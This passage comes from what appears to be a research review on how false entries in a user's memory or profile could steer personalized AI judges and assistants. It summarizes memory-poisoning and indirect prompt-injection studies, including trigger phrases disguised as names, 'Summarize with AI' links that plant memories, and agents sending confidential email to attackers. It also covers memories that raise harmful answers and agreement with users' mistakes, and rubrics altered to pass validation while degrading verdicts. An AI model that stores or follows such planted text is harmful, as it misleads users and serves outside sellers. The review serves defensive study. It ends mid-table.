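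*APeB* (2026), a benchmark for agents that choose items for a user, offers some counterevidence. It replaced each user's history with a stranger's history of the same length, in 500 sessions and with three models. Accuracy stayed close to what the models achieved with no history, while the user's real history improved it substantially. Irrelevant history apparently did little harm on average, but it could still have changed individual choices, since accuracy stays the same if one choice is corrected and another is spoiled. A stranger's history also isn't designed to steer the choice, unlike the seller's.

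Flip rates also don't measure changes in the size of the margin. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained shared reward models on data in which a growing share of the labels was wrong. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average margin in a model with 86 million parameters, and it took 32.6% to do so in one with 2 billion. Accuracy did not fall in proportion to the margin. The correlation between score and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half were wrong. These labels were in the training data, not in one user's record, but the same thing could happen to a personalized judge. Its verdicts would look stable while its scores became less useful for training another model.

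### When the record is a profile

The experiments so far used preference pairs, but many records are text about the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text helps a judge. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that met the user's criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer average scores between 4.3 and 5.0 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the personal criteria, the answers written to meet them averaged about 4.9, and the others about 1.5.

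Adding ten items from the user's history to the prompt made off-the-shelf reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' training, which covered scoring answers to a question but never included a user's old posts alongside it. The researchers then trained a separate model to turn the history into a short list of criteria the user would probably apply. When this list replaced the raw history, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and were often more accurate than with no user information.

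Profiles had mixed effects on judges trained for personalization. Ma and colleagues tried five methods in three subject areas, and profiles improved 12 of the 15 results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but only 5 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

Raw history can therefore make verdicts worse even when all of it is true. This harms the user but may not help the seller, who needs the verdicts to change in a particular direction. Falsifying the user's criteria would give the seller much more control. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the user's true criteria along with the profile, it picked the right answer 97.8 to 99.1% of the time, compared with 72.4 to 75.9% with no user information. A judge that follows true criteria so closely would presumably follow false ones too, although Ma and colleagues did not test this. If so, a false entry does the most damage when it survives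 into the summary or rubric that the judge reads.

Summaries also worked better than full histories in a small study with real listeners. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge predicted which of two recommendation systems each of 47 people would prefer. It agreed with them about 62% of the time when it read their full listening history, and more often when it read a short profile written from that history. In other settings, information about the user helps judges little. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked four judges to predict whether researchers would like parts of a personalized research report. The judges saw the same papers and notes as the researchers, plus six worked examples, but did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

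### When the text tells the judge who to be

Other experiments change the judge's role with an instruction such as "You are a lenient grader." This is a rough stand-in for a line in a user's profile because it is a short text that might change the verdict without changing the answers, though it isn't a fact about the user. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave five small judges six such roles, including strict, lenient and safety-minded ones. The judges were given the reference answer and judged whether a student model's answer was correct, in 64,824 cases per setting.

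The role barely affected the accuracy of the best judges. With quick verdicts, accuracy varied across the six roles by 0.08 points for Qwen3-14B and by 0.55 for Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters. Weaker judges were affected more. The lenient role cut the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because the model began to accept wrong answers that looked like reasonable attempts. The role also affected some judges more when they had time to reason. For Phi-4-mini, the range across roles grew from 1.06 points with quick verdicts to 11.74 with long reasoning, and the strict role lowered accuracy the most.

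These results probably understate how much a false profile could change the verdict on the supplement question. A reference answer limits how far the verdict can move, and there is no reference answer for how much a particular buyer wants to hear about side effects. Accuracy can also stay the same while verdicts change, if a role corrects as many mistakes as it causes.

In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) had six models rate how relevant documents were to search queries, a task with more room for opinion. They told the models to act as various people, some deliberately unsuited to the query, such as a designer of nightclub interiors for a question about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing. Most large models' ratings stayed close to their usual ones. GPT-4o's shifted more,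 especially on longer and more open-ended queries, and the two smallest models were often unstable.

Most of the shifts made a judge uniformly stricter or more lenient, so the larger models' rankings of the search systems changed little. Even GPT-4o's rankings kept a correlation (Kendall's tau) of at least 0.86 with rankings based on human ratings. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one role lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.63. A personalized judge comparing two answers would likewise pick the same one if it became equally strict toward both.

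### Answers that only sound personal

A judge can also reward personalization that isn't there. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 100 ordinary prompts twice, the second time with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well. The model had no information about any user. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then rated all the answers from 1 to 10.

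| What the judge rated | Ordinary answer | Answer that sounds personal |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization, with no user information | 1.90 | 8.89 |
| Personalization, given randomly chosen traits | 4.87 | 5.48 |
| Personalization, given a written persona | 0.81 | 1.78 |
| Overall quality | 8.06 | 6.46 |

With no user information to check against, the judge was almost completely fooled, even though it rated the familiar-sounding answers worse overall. A description of the user greatly reduced the effect but did not remove it. The persona column's averages of 0.81 and, for a smaller model's answers, 0.68 are below the stated minimum of 1, so the column is best read as a comparison and not as points on the scale. With no user information, a merely warm tone also raised an answer's score, from 1.90 to 3.92.

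This weakness is in how the judge evaluates answers, so the seller could exploit it without changing the record, by opening the advertisement with a line about knowing how the buyer likes to decide. The two kinds of tampering might also reinforce each other. If the record contained a false preference for named products and the advertisement referred to it, the record would give the judge a reason to treat the familiar tone as genuine. Spohn and colleagues did not test that combination.

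They did find a way to measure personalization without this bias. Their judge rates one narrow trait at a time, such as persuasiveness, and the test randomly decides whether the simulated user likes or dislikes that trait, so an answer that ignores the user gains as often as it loses. Under this method, all the answers in the table score within about 2% of the midpoint. A study of poisoned records would benefit from the same precaution, because otherwise a judge's scores could rise because of the answers' style rather than the false entries.

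### Direct attacks and stronger judges

There appears to be no published study that measures how a personalized reward model's verdicts change when an attacker falsifies a user's record. This may be partly because of how the field defines its scope. For example, the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues assumes that a judge's weights stay fixed while it evaluates, which excludes judges like P-TTT.

The most similar attacks are on recommendation systems. *The Like Trap* (2026) studies AI agents that scroll through posts and like some of them, on a system that uses past likes to choose what to show next. The attacker publishes posts in five stages and never edits an agent's history directly. During the first 100 rounds, agents liked many of the posts from the first two stages, which helped posts from later stages reach them. Posts from the last stage appeared mainly after round 100. The pattern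 was similar across victim models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek v4 pro. The agents gave every like in their histories themselves, so a check for forged entries would find nothing wrong. A judge that learned from such a history would have the same problem, but *The Like Trap* measures which posts appear and get liked, not how a judge scores two answers.

*Potent but Stealthy* (2025) directly alters individual users' histories in older recommendation systems that predict the next item from a sequence of past ones. Success varied a lot, and on a dataset of beauty products, one of the strongest earlier attacks got its target item into a user's top ten only about 1% of the time. The paper's own attack was less effective when it had to keep the altered history close to the user's normal behavior, and how much less depended on how regular that behavior was. An attacker who wants to change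 a judge's verdict unnoticed might face a similar trade-off.

Tests on stronger judges are also missing. The label-reversal experiment used models with at most 1 billion parameters. Larger models may read labels better, which would make them more accurate and probably easier to mislead with a reversed history. Ma and colleagues included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but their main comparison gave the judges no user information. *EXACT* comes closest to the right setup. It used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge for ten users of a summarization dataset. The prompt included each user's past pairs of summaries, labeled as preferred or not, and asked the judge to choose between two new ones. Swapping those labels and running the judge again would take little extra work.

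## How does an outsider's text end up in a user's memory?

A researcher can easily swap labels because they control the record. The capsule seller doesn't, so they have to get an assistant to write the false entry. The seller's web page might suggest that its readers prefer a named product to a discussion of side effects. For the attack to work, an assistant must read that page while working for the buyer, extract the preference, and store it, perhaps merging it with older entries. When the buyer later asks about sleep, the system must retrieve the entry, and it must change the judge's choice between answers A and B.

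The chance that all of this happens is a product:

P(verdict changes) = P(read) × P(extracted, given read) × P(stored, given extracted) × P(retrieved, given stored) × P(verdict changes, given retrieved).

With invented values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.25, the seller gets an entry into storage about 49% of the time but changes the verdict only about 5% of the time. But a stored entry gets another chance to change a verdict with every relevant question, so a low rate per question can add up. Experiments have measured the middle steps of this chain fairly well, but they usually guarantee that the assistant reads the text, and none of those described here includes a personalized judge.

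### Reading the text

An assistant reads outside text whenever a user asks it to summarize a page, open a document or check email. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when that text contains hidden instructions and the model follows them. A false preference can look like information about the user rather than an instruction.

Ordinary companies are already trying to plant text in assistants' memories. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft described "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that link to an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers call this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

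Over 60 days, they reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the prompts contained wording meant to make the effect last, and the most aggressive ones were written to store whole passages of advertising in memory. The companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools, including website plugins, generate the buttons.

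These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry, how long it lasted, or whether anyone received a different recommendation as a result. The researchers used the method to get a fictional website into an assistant's saved memories, but they say that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier. Their story about a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

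The pre-filled link delivers the company's words as the user's own message, so a system that trusts users more than web pages would trust the company. Dash and colleagues assume that outsiders cannot send messages as the user, so their results don't cover such links. A user can stop the attack by reading the link before clicking, and an assistant could stop it by asking before it saves anything.

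The attack also fails if the assistant never sees the text, which can make a model look safer than it is. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a planted document could make AI agents email confidential material to an attacker. In an early screening of 21 models, the agents searched an index that did not contain the planted document, and none of the 210 runs leaked anything. Once the document was in the index, three Gemini models that had seemed resistant sent the email in 1, 5 and all 10 of their 10 runs, respectively.

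### Extracting a preference

Assistants don't remember everything they read. Dash and colleagues describe four ways in which something gets written to long-term memory:

- A message or document tells the assistant to remember something.
- The operator's standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems relevant.
- The system summarizes a conversation that has grown too long.
- The assistant turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

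The seller's preference could get into the user's memory in any of the first three ways. When the model has a standing instruction to save relevant facts, the preference only has to look relevant. When the model writes a summary, repeating the preference makes it more likely to be included, because the model tends to treat a repeated claim as important.

A stricter rule about what to save can greatly reduce how often false facts enter memory. Dash and colleagues tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same language model. False facts written to look worth saving ended up in memory in 8.33% of attempts on OpenClaw and 64.50% on HERMES, which has a more permissive rule.

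ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a paper accepted at the 2026 Web Conference, is the source of the often-repeated figure that the system created 96% of memory entries unprompted. Eighty people donated their ChatGPT histories, and 65 of them had memory entries, 2,050 in total. The researchers searched the user message before each entry for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%. "Unprompted" slightly overstates the result for the other 96%, because the search could miss requests worded differently.

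The similar share in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* comes from a study of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The study's search covered four languages and allowed for misspellings, so misspelled requests probably don't explain the result. But it too could miss an indirect request.

Neither study looked for attacks, and automatic entries can be accurate. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased from what the user had written, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings have an innocent explanation. For example, one user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. GPT-4o marked the entry as unsupported because it had not seen the file. The case is still relevant to the seller because text from a document apparently ended up in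 a memory about the user.

Another user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Similarly, if someone asks for a summary of a page about capsules, ChatGPT could record that they are interested in capsules, even if the page contains no hidden text.

These figures are for an older design. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a background process it calls "dreaming", which builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations. We can learn little about such a process by counting requests in the message just before each entry, and neither study measured how easily outside text gets into memory through it.

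### Storing and merging

Memory systems also differ in what they keep. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti builds a network of entities and relationships, and Mem0 reduces each session to short facts. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) compared five systems by inserting an attacker's text into the result of a single tool call and tracking it through 93 sequences of ordinary tasks. Four systems stored at least part of the text's meaning in about 98% to 99% of runs. Mem0 did so in 60.75%, possibly because reducing a session to short facts leaves out some of its content.

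GhostWriter, the attack in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, arrives in an email or calendar invitation. It got into memory about 98% of the time on average across five systems and four language models. The rate was below 100% only for systems that transform text before saving it.

Rewriting is a bigger obstacle for attacks that depend on exact wording. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied false claims that take effect only when a later question contains a particular trigger phrase. When they simply joined a trigger to a claim, A-Mem kept the two together in 18% to 37% of attempts and Mem0 in 49% to 58%. In the other attempts, the systems dropped the trigger, reworded it or stored it separately. The paper's attack makes the trigger look like a name, which rewriting tends to preserve, and connects it to the claim in one natural statement. Storage then succeeded in 91% to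 100% of attempts. The seller may not need this technique, because a preference for named products keeps its meaning when paraphrased.

A record that a model saved a memory does not necessarily mean the attack worked. In Leong's tests, GPT-5.6-luna called the tool for saving memories in all 10 runs but never stored the attacker's address. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 occasionally stored the address, but always in a security warning. Such a warning would presumably help the user if a judge read it.

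An earlier version of Leong's experiment had a software bug that discarded the attacker's rule instead of saving it. GPT-5.1 leaked the document in none of 10 runs with the bug and in all 10 runs without the bug. The model was equally vulnerable in both cases, but the bug had hidden this.

Merging entries can help either the attacker or the user. If the buyer's memory already says that they want to hear about risks, a system might keep both entries, combine them or replace the old one with the new. False entries can also multiply, because an agent that retrieves one and acts on it may save a record that repeats the false preference. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. In A-MEM, 40% of the retrievals that returned planted material included at least one copy, or 63% when the attacker had tuned the text to the memory system. Deleting the original entry would leave these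 copies in place.

The user can notice and delete the new entry only if the assistant mentions it or the user checks the memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studies attacks that get personal agents to write to memory without telling the user. The paper presents a benchmark of 108 cases and reports that its own attack was more reliable than seven others on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

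### Retrieving the entry later

Most memory systems compare a new question with the stored entries and return the closest few. They return the seller's entry only if few entries from the buyer's other conversations are closer to the question.

In the MemoryDojo tests, A-MEM retrieved the planted text in 90% of later tasks, Memora in 86%, Letta in 65%, Mem0 in 57% and Graphiti in 33%. Graphiti had stored the text about as often as A-MEM. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned short facts about relationships that didn't include the text.

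These agents started with empty memories, which makes retrieval easier. In a harder test, Yang and colleagues mixed four kinds of tasks and started with about 50 earlier conversations already in memory. With Letta, this reduced retrieval from 55.66% to 7.94% of later tasks, and the agent no longer carried out the attacker's goal in any of them. The attack still sometimes worked with the other four systems.

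An attacker can prepare for this competition by writing text that covers a broad topic, such as health, so that it resembles many possible questions. In *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the system retrieved such text for an average of 61.4% of first questions on the topic, but the rate fell to 42.6% over the first ten questions and 35.4% over the first fifty. A trigger phrase avoids most of this decline. With MemPoison, retrieval stayed above 95% as the number of genuine entries grew from 1,000 to 7,000. But the trigger has to appear in the later question or in something the assistant reads with it.

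Wang and colleagues also planted false claims without a trigger. The three memory systems stored 87% to 100% of these but never returned one as the top result. However, all the test questions contained a trigger that these claims lacked, so a system might well return a preference about sleep aids planted without a trigger when the buyer asks about sleep.

HERMES loads its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, without a search, while OpenClaw searches memory only when the model decides to. Of the stored entries, 64.70% changed later behavior on HERMES and 17.40% did on OpenClaw. For false facts that look worth saving, multiplying the storage rate by the rate of later effect implies that 27% of all attempts change later behavior on HERMES and 0.5% do on OpenClaw.

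Attacks that get stored more often can be less likely to have an effect once stored. On OpenClaw, direct commands to remember something were stored in 18.25% of attempts, and 44.23% of the stored entries later changed the agent's behavior. Commands triggered by an ordinary user reply such as "yes" were stored in 67.89% of attempts, but only 13.79% of those entries had a later effect. Across all attempts, the two kinds of attack changed the agent's later behavior about equally often, at 8% and 9%.

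### Following the entry

A model can also retrieve a false entry and ignore it. When the agent retrieved the planted text in MemoryDojo's basic test, it carried out the attacker's goal in only 14% to 24% of tasks, depending on the memory system. After an automated process tuned the text to each system, the range was 29% to 64%. With Letta, the rate rose from 24% to 64% even though slightly fewer entries were stored, so nearly all of the attack's improvement came after storage.

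Tuned text can also be less conspicuous at first. With Mem0, it affected 9.68% of the tasks in which the agent first read it but 21.02% of later tasks. An operator who checks an assistant's behavior only while it reads a page could miss an attack that works mainly through memory.

How the system presents memories seems to matter. GhostWriter changed the agent's behavior in about 60% of cases on average. On ExpeL, which treats memories as examples of past work rather than established facts, the rate ranged from 28% to 63%, depending on the language model. Politely worded false facts were also much less effective when following them meant breaking a limit set by the user, such as never sending an email without review. A clear rule from the buyer, such as requiring answers to always mention drug interactions, might protect a judge similarly.

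The choice of test task can hide the effect of a false entry. In Leong's main test, the user asked the agent to draft an email, and an attack counted as successful if the agent sent one to the attacker. GPT-5.4 stored the attacker's forwarding rule in all 40 runs but never sent anything. When a follow-up test supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 sent it to the attacker in all 20 runs, so its earlier score of zero did not mean it was refusing to follow the rule. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also scored zero in the main test, sent the email to the attacker in 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

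Researchers could make the same mistake with a judge that still picks answer A when its record contains a false entry, because that entry might change the verdict between two more closely matched answers.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

| Study | Attacker's access | Memory systems and models | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, InjecMEM | One message to the assistant, plus the model's weights | MemoryOS and MemGPT; mainly a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | The entry comes back and the assistant gives the attacker's chosen answer | 35.6% of questions on the topic with MemoryOS, 18.1% with MemGPT |
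| Wang and colleagues, MemPoison | Shared conversations or outside content, plus a local search model for preparing the trigger | A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0; seven models, including GPT-4o-mini | The answer follows the false claim when the question contains the trigger | 77% to 95% |
| Yang and colleagues, MemoryDojo | One tool result | A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora; mainly GPT-5.6-Luna | The agent carries out the attacker's goal in a later task | 8% to 21% of later tasks; 9% to 46% with tuned text |
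| *When Agents Remember Too Much*, GhostWriter | An email or calendar invitation | A-Mem, ExpeL, Letta, Mem0 and MemoryOS; four models | The entry changes the agent's response or action | About 60% on average |
| Dash and colleagues, MPBench | Text in a page, file, email or tool result | OpenClaw and HERMES; GPT-OSS-120B | Storage, then changed behavior among stored cases | 34% and 67% stored; 17% and 65% of those had a later effect |
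| Leong, tests of hosted models | Two planted documents in the agent's index | One set of memory tools; 29 hosted models | The agent emails the attacker | At least 9 of 10 runs for 7 models, some runs for 11, none for 11 |

The success rates in this table cover different sets of questions and tasks, so they don't show that MemPoison is the strongest attack or MemoryDojo's the weakest. MemPoison's rate covers only questions that contain the trigger, while MemoryDojo's covers every later task, including many to which the planted text may not have been relevant. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated per task or per sequence of tasks. When Yang and colleagues filled Memora with earlier conversations, the attack succeeded in 5.32% of later tasks but at least once in 45.16% of the task sequences.

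Some rates also count only the cases where earlier steps succeeded. Tian and colleagues report that the assistant gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time once MemoryOS had retrieved the planted entry. Retrieval succeeded 46.5% of the time, so the overall rate was 0.465 × 0.766, or 35.6%. The meaning of "attack success rate" also varies between papers. Wang and colleagues use it for the share of questions that end in the attacker's answer, while Dash and colleagues use it to measure storage.

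The experiments also differed in how much they helped the attacker. In Leong's experiment, the user asked the agent to find and save compliance rules, exactly the kind of text the attacker had planted. Tian and colleagues prepared their attack with full access to the model's weights. Wang and colleagues started with 2,000 genuine entries in memory, while GhostWriter's agents remembered one simulated work week.

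Comparisons within a study are more informative. Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks through five memory systems, and Dash and colleagues ran the same language model in two agent systems. The choice of system made a large difference in both studies, so an operator who adds memory to a judge should test that system.

### From an assistant's memory to a judge's verdict

None of the six experiments measures whether a judge changed its evaluation of an answer. InjecMEM and MemPoison measure the assistant's answers, Leong measures an action, sending an email, and the other three count changed answers, actions or both. Dash and colleagues come closest to measuring a changed preference. Their storage test can count entries about what the user supposedly prefers, but it shows only that the record changed. Microsoft counted attempts to influence recommendations, and the two ChatGPT studies examined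 stored entries without any attack.

A judge may access the same memory differently from the assistant. The judge that Ryan and colleagues tested was given the whole list, which is closer to how HERMES works than to how OpenClaw does. Such a judge would receive the seller's entry with every question, including those for which a search would have missed it. So even if the assistant rarely retrieves the entry, the judge may still receive it.

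It is harder to predict whether the judge would follow the entry. Many of the experiments asked an agent to do something odd, such as copying a stranger on confidential email, which a well-trained model might refuse to do. But a personalized judge is supposed to favor answers that suit the user's stated preferences. If the seller's entry looks like an ordinary preference, the judge may follow it more readily than an agent follows an instruction to copy a stranger on email.

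But one note about named products might not outweigh the cautious buyer's real history. The seller would have a better chance with a new user who has almost no history, or after the assistant has copied the false preference into several entries that appear to confirm one another.

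## Can ordinary-looking facts and criteria make a judge favor worse answers?

True memories sometimes lead assistants to give worse answers, and criteria that most people would find reasonable can lead judges to give worse verdicts. An attacker can therefore plant something that doesn't look like an attack. Most studies of true memories measure the answers assistants write, not the scores judges give. Their results may not apply to judges, because a judge might mark down a bad answer that an assistant would write.

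### True memories and harmful requests

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, tested whether ordinary memories make assistants more willing to help with harmful requests. They gave assistants ten simulated users' histories of harmless conversations about hobbies, work and daily life. Each assistant received the same harmful requests both without memories and with three retrieved memories. An automatic detector counted answers as harmful if they accepted the request and gave usable details.

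| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With memory, across five memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The relative increases ranged from 15.8% to 243.7%, though the largest was so high partly because DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely gave harmful answers without memory.

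Guo and colleagues call this "intent legitimation," meaning that the model treats a personal detail as a sign that the request is innocent. In one example, an assistant that remembered a user's hiking trips read a dangerous request as a question about campfires. Zhang, Chen and colleagues got a similar effect in *Beyond Similarity* from users who mentioned a hobby in advance to make a later request look innocent, but the users in Guo and colleagues' work had not planned anything.

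The subject of the memories mattered more than their number. When the researchers added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as illness or money trouble, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose mainly for requests on a matching subject. For other subjects, the rate stayed about the same or fell.

A short reminder not to use personal information to justify risky requests helped. With GPT-4o-mini, it lowered the harmful rate from 28.7% to 19.6% on the MemOS memory system and from 29.7% to 24.1% on A-Mem. MemOS still answered questions from memory about as well, but A-Mem's score on this task fell by 18.6%.

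These are all effects on answers. The study's detector was meant to measure harm, not how well an answer suits the user, so we can't infer from its results how a personalized judge would score the same answers.

### Agreement with users' mistakes

Memory can also make an assistant repeat a user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the assistant a multiple-choice question on the same subject. The assistant received either the whole conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong option on questions it had answered correctly with no context.

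| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On the moral questions, Mem0 reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 94.8% to 55.7%, not much better than guessing between two options. Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with the user's mistake rose from 1.6% to 40.2%, and Kimi K2.5's reached 69.8%.

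Much of the problem comes from what the notes leave out. Mem0 kept an average of only 1.3 notes from each moral conversation and mostly recorded what the user had said, so the rate was similar whether the simulated assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction. Zep also keeps some of what the assistant said, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant argued against the mistake.

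The way the prompt introduces the text also affects the model's answers. In one comparison, the model received the full conversation under both prompts, but introducing it as memories raised agreement with the user's mistake on moral questions from 12.6% to 21.4%. An operator who labels a judge's input as "what we know about this user" might see a similar effect.

True beliefs also had a strong influence, so the models rely on the record whether it is right or wrong. When the user had been right and the model wrong, the model corrected 86.7% of its errors on moral questions and 37.8% on science after seeing Mem0's notes. With the full conversation, it corrected 72.3% and 40.1%.

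The moral questions are probably the better guide to personalized judges, which mostly deal with matters of taste and values. The comparison is still awkward, because Bensal and colleagues count it as a failure when the model adopts a user's unusual moral rule in its advice. If a judge's job is to predict which answer that user would prefer, adopting the rule may give the correct prediction.

The effect also appears in creative work. An earlier version of *Recalling Too Well* reports that 87% to 91% of creative outputs matched irrelevant preferences when the model had them stored in memory, compared with 47% to 55% when it had the plain chat history instead.

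Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. Adding a warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions lowered the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation lowered it to 20.3%, although the notes then often recorded the assistant's correction as the user's belief. Replacing the notes with a prose summary lowered it most, to 12.8%, and slightly improved scores on a separate recall test. The summaries had no way to reconcile old and new information, so they might work less well over a long history.

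Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much higher failure rates in *PersistBench*, which gave 18 models a list of memories and a question. One failure, with a median rate of 53%, was bringing in a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life. The other, with a median rate of about 97%, was deferring to the user's stored beliefs when the question called for an objective answer.

In those figures, a model failed a question if any of its three answers failed. With only one answer counted per question, the medians are about 28% and 87%. The researchers used an automated search to find memories and questions that caused failures, so the rates describe hard cases rather than everyday use.

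The memories seem to cause most of the failures. In a smaller test, deference rates ranged from 59% to 100% across models when they had the user's own memories, and from 6% to 42% when they had someone else's. With no memories, five models still failed about 30% of the deference questions on average. Some of those failures may be the judge's mistakes, because it was given the memories even when the model was not. Its pass or fail decisions matched a human annotator's only about 78% of the time.

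That judge read the user's memories, as a personalized judge would, but was instructed to penalize answers that deferred to them. So a judge can read a user's record without rewarding answers that agree with it. A personalized judge is more exposed because it is usually instructed to reward such agreement.

Filtering out memories is a crude solution. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only memories that closely resembled the question. The strictest setting cut deference from 88% to 14%, but it also raised the models' failure rate on questions that required a memory from 20% to 97%.

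Personal information doesn't always make models more agreeable. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models random descriptions of a user's age, education, personality and other traits. The models offered more emotional support, but when asked for personal advice, they also challenged the user's view of the problem more often. In debates, they became more open to the user's position. On factual questions, they did not systematically agree more with the user's errors.

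These descriptions contained traits, while the memories Bensal and colleagues used contained mistaken beliefs about the question being asked. That probably explains much of the difference. A note that the buyer is 45 and outgoing would be of little use to the capsule seller, but a note that the buyer considers long lists of side effects alarmist might help.

### The same filings, different scores

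None of the experiments so far measured how personal information changes an evaluation. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) comes closer, though it measured effects on answers rather than scores. It tested AI agents on questions about company filings and found that personal information contradicting the correct answer lowered accuracy substantially, and by more than having the user dispute a correct answer.

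*The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models score 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large US companies. Each model gave two scores between −1 (pessimistic) and +1 (optimistic). One rated the evidence alone, and the models were told that this score must not depend on the user. The other was a personalized recommendation. The researchers then gave the models different investor roles, such as a short seller, who profits when a share price falls.

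The evidence score still shifted. Across the four roles with the strongest effects, the average shift was 0.20 points, ranging from 0.02 for one Gemma model to 0.40 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The roles also influenced which passages the system retrieved, but 69% of the shift remained when every role received the same passages.

The researchers also kept the model in the role of a neutral analyst and described the same outlook as the user's, which is a closer match to a user record. Replacing the short seller role with a matching user worried about losses reduced the shift by 51% to 87%, depending on the model. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the chipmaker AMD's evidence at +0.30 and its suitability for this user at −0.20, much as the prompt intended. Across models, though, the user's outlook still had some effect on the evidence score.

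This effect was on evaluations of companies, not answers. Asaad and colleagues also measured how far scores moved from the model's own neutral score, so a shifted score isn't necessarily wrong. If every company's score fell by the same amount, their order wouldn't change.

With DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect that remained under a user profile was two to four times larger for smaller companies than for the largest ones, so a user's outlook could change how a small company ranks against a large one. Asaad and colleagues suggest that models rely more on the user's outlook when a document is unfamiliar or less standardized. A judge might do the same with an answer about an obscure supplement.

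### A rubric that passes its test and fails elsewhere

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about judges. It showed that someone who can edit only a judge's rubric can make the judge's verdicts worse on one kind of question without lowering its score on the test developers use to approve the rubric. The judge's weights, the questions and the answers stay the same.

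They call this rubric-induced preference drift. It involves two sets of comparisons, each with a label for the better answer. Developers check the rubric on the benchmark set, then use it on the target set without checking it there. If R is the original rubric and R′ the altered one, drift requires both of these conditions:

accuracy on the target with R′ < accuracy on the target with R − τ

accuracy on the benchmark with R′ ≥ accuracy on the benchmark with R − ε

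Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels. τ is the loss of accuracy that counts as drift, and ε is the small drop in benchmark score that is allowed. Without the benchmark condition, the rubric would just be a bad one that developers could catch and reject.

The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly rewrite the rubric in an automated search, then selected a version that did well on the benchmark and badly on the target. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for a better rubric, not a harmful one. Qwen3-14B was the judge during the search, and the researchers then gave the finished rubrics, unchanged, to two other judges. Each cell shows accuracy with the original rubric, then with the altered one, on comparisons that the search had not used.

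| Task | Benchmark, Qwen3-14B | Target, Qwen3-14B | Target, Gemma-3-27B | Target, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
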